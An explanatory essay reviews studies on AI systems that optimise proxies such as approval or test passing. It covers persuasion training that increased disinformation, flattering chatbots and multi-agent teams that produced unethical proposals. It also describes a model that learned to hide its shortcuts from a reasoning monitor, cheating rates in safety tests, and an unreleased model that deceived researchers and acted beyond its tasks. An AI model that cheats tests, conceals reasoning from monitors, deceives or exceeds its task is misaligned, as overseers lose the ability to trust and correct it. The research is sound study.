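Feeds can only choose among posts that somebody has written. Language models write the posts, so a company can train them directly on whatever persuades people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what this does to honesty. (Their title alludes to an essay by Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.)

The experiments used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models competed in three simulated markets, writing sales pitches based on Amazon descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. The models were instructed to stay truthful.

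Training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote two competing messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Another language model played 20 different people, who each gave their thoughts on the messages and picked one.
3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.
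4. The trained model then wrote messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. El and Zou compared these with messages from the untrained model, and a separate language model checked them for harmful content.

The audience never saw the original product description or article. If a pitch claimed that a watch case was made of soft silicone, and the description didn't mention silicone, the audience couldn't know that the claim was unsupported. Truthfulness was therefore an omitted feature, except where a lie was implausible enough for the audience to reject it.

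The table gives the share of messages that the checking model classified as harmful, before and after the version of training that used the audience's thoughts.

| Type of harm | Qwen, before and after | Relative change | Llama, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.91% to 1.27% | +40% | 2.28% to 2.60% | +14% |
| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.69% to 29.87% | +12% | 23.02% to 24.97% | +8% |
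| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.70% to 7.23% | +27% | 5.08% to 6.41% | +26% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.60% to 1.86% | +16% | 0.98% to 1.37% | +40% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.66% to 4.79% | +189% | 7.78% to 5.53% | −29% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten cases. The relative changes look alarming partly because the starting rates were low. A 40% rise in Qwen's misleading sales pitches means about four more among 1,024, which could easily be chance. The largest change, from about 17 Qwen posts containing disinformation to 49, is harder to attribute to chance. But the number of Llama posts containing disinformation fell from about 80 to 57 after the same training for the same market. El and Zou don't explain this exception, which shows that training for popularity doesn't always make a model less truthful, even when the audience can't check the facts.

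The benefits were also modest. El and Zou measured how often the trained model beat the untrained one, where 50% would be a tie. With the training shown in the table, Llama won about 56% of contests in sales and 55% in elections, and Qwen won about 58% on social media. The paper's abstract describes these margins as increases in sales, vote share and engagement, although there were no actual purchases or votes. It also combines results from different models, for example by setting Llama's gain in elections beside Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

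In sales, under the simpler version of the training, the model whose win rate rose more had the smaller increase in misleading pitches. Llama's win rate rose by 6.3 percentage points, and its misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.41%. Qwen's win rate rose by less than a tenth of a point, yet its misleading pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. If lying were what won over the audience, the larger gain should usually have come with the larger increase in dishonesty. Some of the added dishonesty may therefore be a side effect of retraining a small model on its own writing rather than the reason its pitches won more often.

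The categories also cover harms of very different sizes. One post counted as disinformation because it said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. Voters are entitled to like populist rhetoric, even though it may be unwelcome.

El and Zou tested whether the persuasion worked on people by showing participants pairs of product descriptions. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This is good evidence that training on simulated customers can make a model's writing more appealing to real ones. It doesn't show that the participants were deceived or bought something they regretted, and real shops also face returns, bad reviews and laws against false advertising. The experiment is best read as showing that pursuing popularity can make a model less truthful, but it doesn't reliably estimate by how much.

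### Chatbots that flatter their users

Chatbot companies also learn from their users' approval, and OpenAI made a well-known mistake in doing so. In April 2025, it updated the model behind ChatGPT, which then flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another reward that limited flattery. Trials with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the trial results and released the update.

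Both sides of the argument can cite this episode. A measure of approval went up while the product got worse, as the theory predicts, but people noticed, complained and got it fixed in less than a week, as the sceptics would expect. However, the flattery was crude enough for users to mock, and milder flattery might please people without any of them suspecting a problem.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this milder kind in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Across 11 leading models, they found that AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their own lives. Those given a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and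 less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways.

The same people rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. This is one of the clearest cases of a proxy and an omitted feature moving in opposite directions. A company that trained on those ratings would get more flattery, and its figures for satisfaction and repeat use would both make the product appear to be improving. Some of the harm would also fall on the friend or partner on the other side of the quarrel, who never used the chatbot and so can't rate it.

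The experiments measured people's intentions soon after a conversation. Nobody tracked whether they lost friends over the following year, and some may have been right to stand firm. There is good evidence that flattery changes people's judgement, but only indirect evidence so far that it damages their lives.

### Shortcuts and cheating in recent models

For more advanced models working on tasks such as writing software, the proxy is instead a test of whether the work is finished. A model can sometimes pass the test without doing the work. Developers want to train this behaviour away, but they can only penalise the shortcuts they detect.

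In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem. The number of shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning could have mistaken this silence for a large improvement.

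Here the proxy was itself a safety measure. Developers wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, so they penalised it for mentioning them, and it mentioned them less. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. The 61% fall doesn't measure how many shortcuts the model took, so it is unclear whether that number also fell.

Models vary widely in how often they cheat. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, with results for 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

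These are all recent commercial models whose makers reward them for completing tasks. If rewarding a measurable goal were enough to produce a lot of cheating, their cheating rates should be much closer together. Even two models from Google differed by a factor of nearly eight. Something about how companies design and train their models must matter a great deal, which supports the sceptics. But the figures don't show which design choices made the difference, and competition might not favour careful design if customers can't tell which models cheat.

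The rates also depend on the scenarios and on what testers count as cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat in its tests, and it used another language model to read the full record of each model's reasoning and actions. Because this monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its results as minimums. Google's accident suggests that a monitor could miss more cases if a model has learned not to write about its shortcuts.

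Neither Gray Swan's rates nor Google's result measures harm to people. A model that cheats on a laboratory test wastes some computing time. The same behaviour in accounting or medical software could be serious, depending on what the software controls and whether anyone checks its work.

### Losses that build up across a society

Christiano's story and the argument about institutions both concern changes that take years and affect everyone. The experiments on feeds lasted from ten days to about six months, and those on flattery measured people's reactions to a few conversations. Experiments this short can easily miss a slow effect. Suppose engagement ranking widened the gap in warmth between the parties by 0.15 degrees a year, a quarter of its average growth rate in the United States. The gap would widen by less than a tenth of a degree in six months, far too little for any of these experiments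 to detect, but by 3 degrees in twenty years, twice the reduction that Stray and colleagues achieved. The effect could also fade as people got used to their feeds, and a short experiment would miss that too.

Running the same experiments for longer would solve only part of the problem, because the people in the control group live in the same society as everyone else. For example, if newspapers write angrier headlines because these do well in ranked feeds, people with chronological feeds see them too. They also vote in elections where politicians may have adopted the same tactic. Subtracting one group's results from the other's removes any effect that the two groups share. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that the long-term effects on what people see may be greater if users have learned to write what ranks well. Stray and colleagues think that changes in what people choose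 to write could matter even more than the other effects their experiment missed.

Studying whole countries avoids this difficulty but creates others. Affective polarisation in the United States has been growing for about four decades, so it began long before platforms ranked feeds, and many other things changed over the same period. Comparing a country that banned engagement ranking with a similar neighbour that kept it might give better evidence. Researchers would need to decide beforehand what to measure, including things that no platform records, such as whether people still trust the same sources of fact or can still get a harmful policy changed. They would then have to wait years, during which both countries would keep adopting AI for other purposes.

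## Evidence on whether aligned AI systems and human correction are enough

Slow harms do less damage if people catch them early, and some sceptics expect truthful, obedient AI advisers to help people do so. These sceptics usually picture one AI system with one owner, but companies increasingly give a job to a team of AI agents, in which one agent divides up the work and the others carry it out. The protection then depends on whether agents that behave well individually also behave well as a team.

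### Giving the same job to one agent or a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single AI agents and to "AI organisations". An AI organisation here is a group of agents with different roles that exchange messages and work towards a common goal. In the main comparison, every agent ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. (Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes it.)

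Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy, each based on a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In one, a bank wants 25% more profit from lending and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minorities who refinance or pay late fees. The consultancy's agents emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final proposal. Language models then scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on how well it served the client and, separately, on how well it fitted the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude (the ethics score).

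The other two tasks went to a software team. One was to recommend 50 news articles that would get many views, from a collection in which false articles tended to get more. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. These tasks needed no judge, because the researchers could count the false articles and the missed cases.

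On average, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the ethics scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more requests, and refusals received close to full marks. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

For example, in response to the bank's request, a single agent refused to target vulnerable people and suggested clearer fees and financial education instead. Its response scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation of agents proposed finding profitable customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000, and offering new loans to people who were about to pay off their old ones. Its proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. Some of the agents had raised concerns, which the organisation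 addressed by adding a plan to document business reasons in case regulators asked.

The client would probably have preferred the organisation's proposal. The developer and the user wanted different things, and the team gave the user more of what the user wanted. This gives less reason to hope that restraints built into AI will replace the employee who refuses an order.

### Why the teams behaved worse

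Shen and colleagues read the agents' exchanges and found two causes. The first was the division of labour. A manager agent split up the job, and anything it left out of the sub-tasks tended to be lost, whereas a single agent could see the whole problem. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that only had to search the web or project revenue did not.

In one run of the news task, an agent in a team wrote documentation saying that the system should minimise misinformation. Another agent wrote ranking code that did the opposite, putting the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were false, compared with 20% for a single agent. Both missed the client's target of less than 5%.

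The second cause was that agents didn't correct one another. In the consultancy, agents with narrow tasks ignored emails from agents that objected, then left those agents off later emails. The agent writing the proposal therefore heard mostly from agents willing to go along.

As a safeguard against this, a second agent on the software team had to approve each piece of work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. One reviewer approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation, even though it had written a fairly balanced ranking method itself. These exchanges show that simple review often failed, but not how much worse the teams would have done without it. The paper's introduction mentions experiments with review as a remedy, but the paper reports no results from them.

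Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with between 3 and 16 agents in hierarchies, flat groups and other structures. The structure made little difference, and mattered much less than how many of the agents had instructions to ignore ethics.

### How far the result applies

A language model might give high marks for cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals. The raters didn't know whether a single agent or an organisation had written each one, and were asked to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and organisations' proposals 0.38. The language models' averages for the same proposals were 0.85 and 0.42.

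The gap was somewhat smaller in the human ratings than in the models' scores, but still large. The two agreed only moderately on individual proposals (a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed, and none of the raters was an ethics specialist. The scores are good enough to show that the teams did worse, but not to rank individual proposals.

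The result also depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The table shows single agents' lead on ethics, with all scores converted to a 0–1 scale.

| Task | Lead with Opus 4.1 | Lead with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

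In the first two rows, the newer model almost removed the problem. In the news task, it made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap between them didn't change. Of the three other models, Claude Sonnet 4 had a large gap, while the two from OpenAI had little or none. A small gap wasn't always a sign of good behaviour, since GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's agents often couldn't format their emails correctly.

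This partly supports the sceptics, because better training of individual models seems to fix much of the problem. But testing Opus 4.5 alone could not have shown that its teams would do well on sepsis and still lag on news, so developers who want to know how a team behaves have to test the team itself.

### People whom the assistant isn't helping

Even a single assistant that serves its user well can make life harder for other people. If a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, for example, other staff find it harder to arrange their own work, even though the assistant isn't trying to obstruct them. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a simulation with a user, an assistant and a bystander.

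They needed a way to measure the bystander's influence without knowing what the bystander wanted. They used

influence = *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the series of actions the bystander takes over the next few moves, and *S* is the state of the world afterwards. *I* is *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one reveals about the other. It is high if the bystander's choices affect what happens.

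In a single move, the bystander picks one of four directions at random. If each direction leads to a different square, the choice has 2 bits of influence on where the bystander ends up. If boxes block three of the directions, three of the four choices leave the bystander in the same place, and the influence falls to about 0.8 bits. If boxes block every direction, the influence is zero.

Yang and colleagues looked three moves ahead and added up the bystander's influence over a whole run. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this total was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. The resulting rates measure how often this happened, but not how much influence the bystander lost.

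The simulated world was a grid of 25 squares containing walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal square, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. Yang and colleagues trained assistants with two objectives. The first rewarded an assistant for increasing the user's influence, measured the same way as the bystander's. The second had the assistant work out the user's current goal and help the user reach it. They tested four levels of ability, with 100 random layouts for each. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

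| What the assistant could do | Objective: user's influence | Objective: user's current goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bottom row compares equally capable assistants in the same layouts, so the difference between 27% and 96% comes from the objective. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's current goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The objective based on the user's influence models the bystander as moving at random, so the assistant has less to gain from freezing anyone.

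Some bystanders lost out because the assistant neglected them. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner with a box in the way. The assistant could have moved the box but learned to leave it there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

Yang and colleagues added the bystander's influence to the assistant's objective in 106 layouts where an assistant that maximised only the user's influence had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's influence rose in 52% of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. People buying an assistant for themselves might well choose one that ignores bystanders. Someone would also have to decide how much weight each bystander deserves, and there is no neutral way to do that.

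The experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that AI systems which serve their users well will leave everyone else as free as before. But a simulation on a grid of 25 squares can't show how often office software will harm colleagues. The simulated bystander also never adapts or complains, whereas real colleagues would soon complain about the meeting rooms.

### Whether people keep their own judgement

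Complaints only help if people realise that something is wrong. *Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence on whether they do, from about 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

The researchers call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This is different from losing influence over society. Prisoners who see their situation clearly and act on their own values count as empowered in this sense, although they can change very little.

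A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for this kind of harm. They looked for three patterns:

- **Reality distortion:** the AI confirms a false belief, or claims to know something it can't, such as what a user's former partner is thinking.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user asks the AI to decide who is right or whether somebody is a good person, and the AI gives a verdict.
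- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by asking the AI to write every message in a romance and then sending them unchanged.

One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each pattern. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though this is a fairly lenient test when there are only four levels.

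Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two patterns were severe in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Milder cases were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate level of one pattern, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion.

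The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief with the AI's help, and in 0.018% a user appeared to have acted against their own values. They found no signs of harm involving value judgements. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

Users who had sent messages written by the AI often regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", but most of those who had adopted a false belief, including conspiracy theories about people stalking them, went on believing it. People seem to notice a mistake when something visible goes wrong, such as an argument with a partner. They get no similar warning when they hold a false belief, and somebody else usually has to correct it.

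Users' ratings wouldn't help a company find these cases. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three patterns got more approval than average. So did conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Approval was below average only when the user showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement.

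Training on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. To test this, the researchers used a model of the kind that developers use to score answers during training to choose among Claude's replies to 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not make disempowering answers much more or less common, so this kind of training may not cause the harm, but it also seems to do little to prevent it.

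In the sample of rated conversations, all three patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released its Claude 4 models. The researchers don't attribute the change to any one cause. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. The people leaving ratings may also have changed, because better models make fewer basic errors for users to complain about, which leaves personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of the rise, since rates went up within those topics too.

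The low rates support the sceptics' view that most people keep their judgement most of the time. But the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether anyone's judgement weakened over months. The data also don't show how the leaders of countries and companies use AI, and the claim that truthful advisers would protect people depends heavily on those leaders.

### Whether employers still need people

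Clear judgement is less useful to people who have lost their leverage, and most people's leverage comes from work. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, published figures on American white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that there were about 31.9 million of these jobs, 1.5 million (about 4%) fewer than the 33.4 million projected from the 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

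According to the report, the shortfall in workers came from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. The report also says AI may not explain the whole shortfall. Higher interest rates discourage hiring, and companies that hired huge numbers of people during the pandemic had reason to hire fewer afterwards.

Other evidence points more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed across the whole economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records up to September 2025 and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment among experienced workers held steady. The estimate allows for firm-wide shocks, so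 a general hiring freeze can't easily explain the difference. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does people's tasks instead of helping with them.

Many of the young people affected seem to have found other work. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares graduates by how exposed their degree subjects are to AI. For the most exposed graduates, employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into industries that pay less.

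In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations up to 2025. They found no detectable change in employment where people used AI most, but real wage growth there declined by 6.7%. Averages for whole occupations could hide job losses among the youngest workers, which might explain the employment result. It wouldn't explain the wage result, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers mostly adjusted by employing fewer people rather than by lowering pay.

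Together, these studies make it likely that AI has reduced the demand for young office workers. They give much less support to the claim that institutions are ceasing to need people, since the rest of the economy added about six times as many jobs as white-collar work lost. People will lose little leverage if they keep moving into other jobs where employers need them just as much.

Entry-level jobs may still matter more than one would expect from their number, because junior staff become the experts who can check an AI system's work or take it over. A company that stops hiring juniors saves money now, but in fifteen years it may have nobody who can do this.

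### How quickly people correct a problem

Some recent corrections have been fast. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had decided in September 2026 not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model for safety reasons. According to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. But in internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

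OpenAI stopped this model before any customer could use it, during a race in which it had released several other models that month. This is good evidence that a company can put safety ahead of a launch. However, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, as sceptics who trust in market discipline would expect, because buyers don't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. The episode doesn't show what a company would do with a model that pleased its users and harmed other people. The correction also covered only one model and depended on the company's own tests and standards.

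Correction has been much slower for social media feeds. Shen and colleagues point to Meta's internal research, which found that Instagram's recommendations steered vulnerable teenagers towards content that promoted eating disorders. The Wall Street Journal published details of the company's research on teenagers in September 2021, and 42 state attorneys general sued Meta about two years later, in 2023. Filing a lawsuit doesn't change a feed, though a court order could affect far more people than any company's decision about one model. But these states could point to a serious harm to an identifiable group of children. It would be harder to sue over the slight increases in political hostility that researchers have linked to some feeds.

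The ten consultancy tasks in Shen and colleagues' experiment also come from cases in which regulators eventually acted. Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion after cheating on emissions tests. Countrywide Financial paid $335 million over discriminatory lending, but by then families had lost their homes. Such penalties may still deter other companies. The list is weak evidence of how often correction works, because it includes only companies that regulators caught.

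A fall in hiring is harder to correct than any of these problems, because no single company is responsible and there is no product to withdraw. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal from Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy. Sperling wants governments to spend revenue from AI-driven growth on creating jobs in care, education and public services, and to prioritise full employment over cash payments. One of his reasons is that "tighter job markets give workers options", which is close to the argument that people are safer when institutions need them.

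RAISE US has started on a smaller scale. In *AI is plowing through the workplace*, Boak (2026) reported that it had more than $500 million for training and other programmes, beginning in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so some organisations that build AI are helping to fund or run the response to it. The money comes to just over $330 for each of the 1.5 million missing jobs. That is enough to test which kinds of training work, but replacing the jobs would take far more money, probably from governments.
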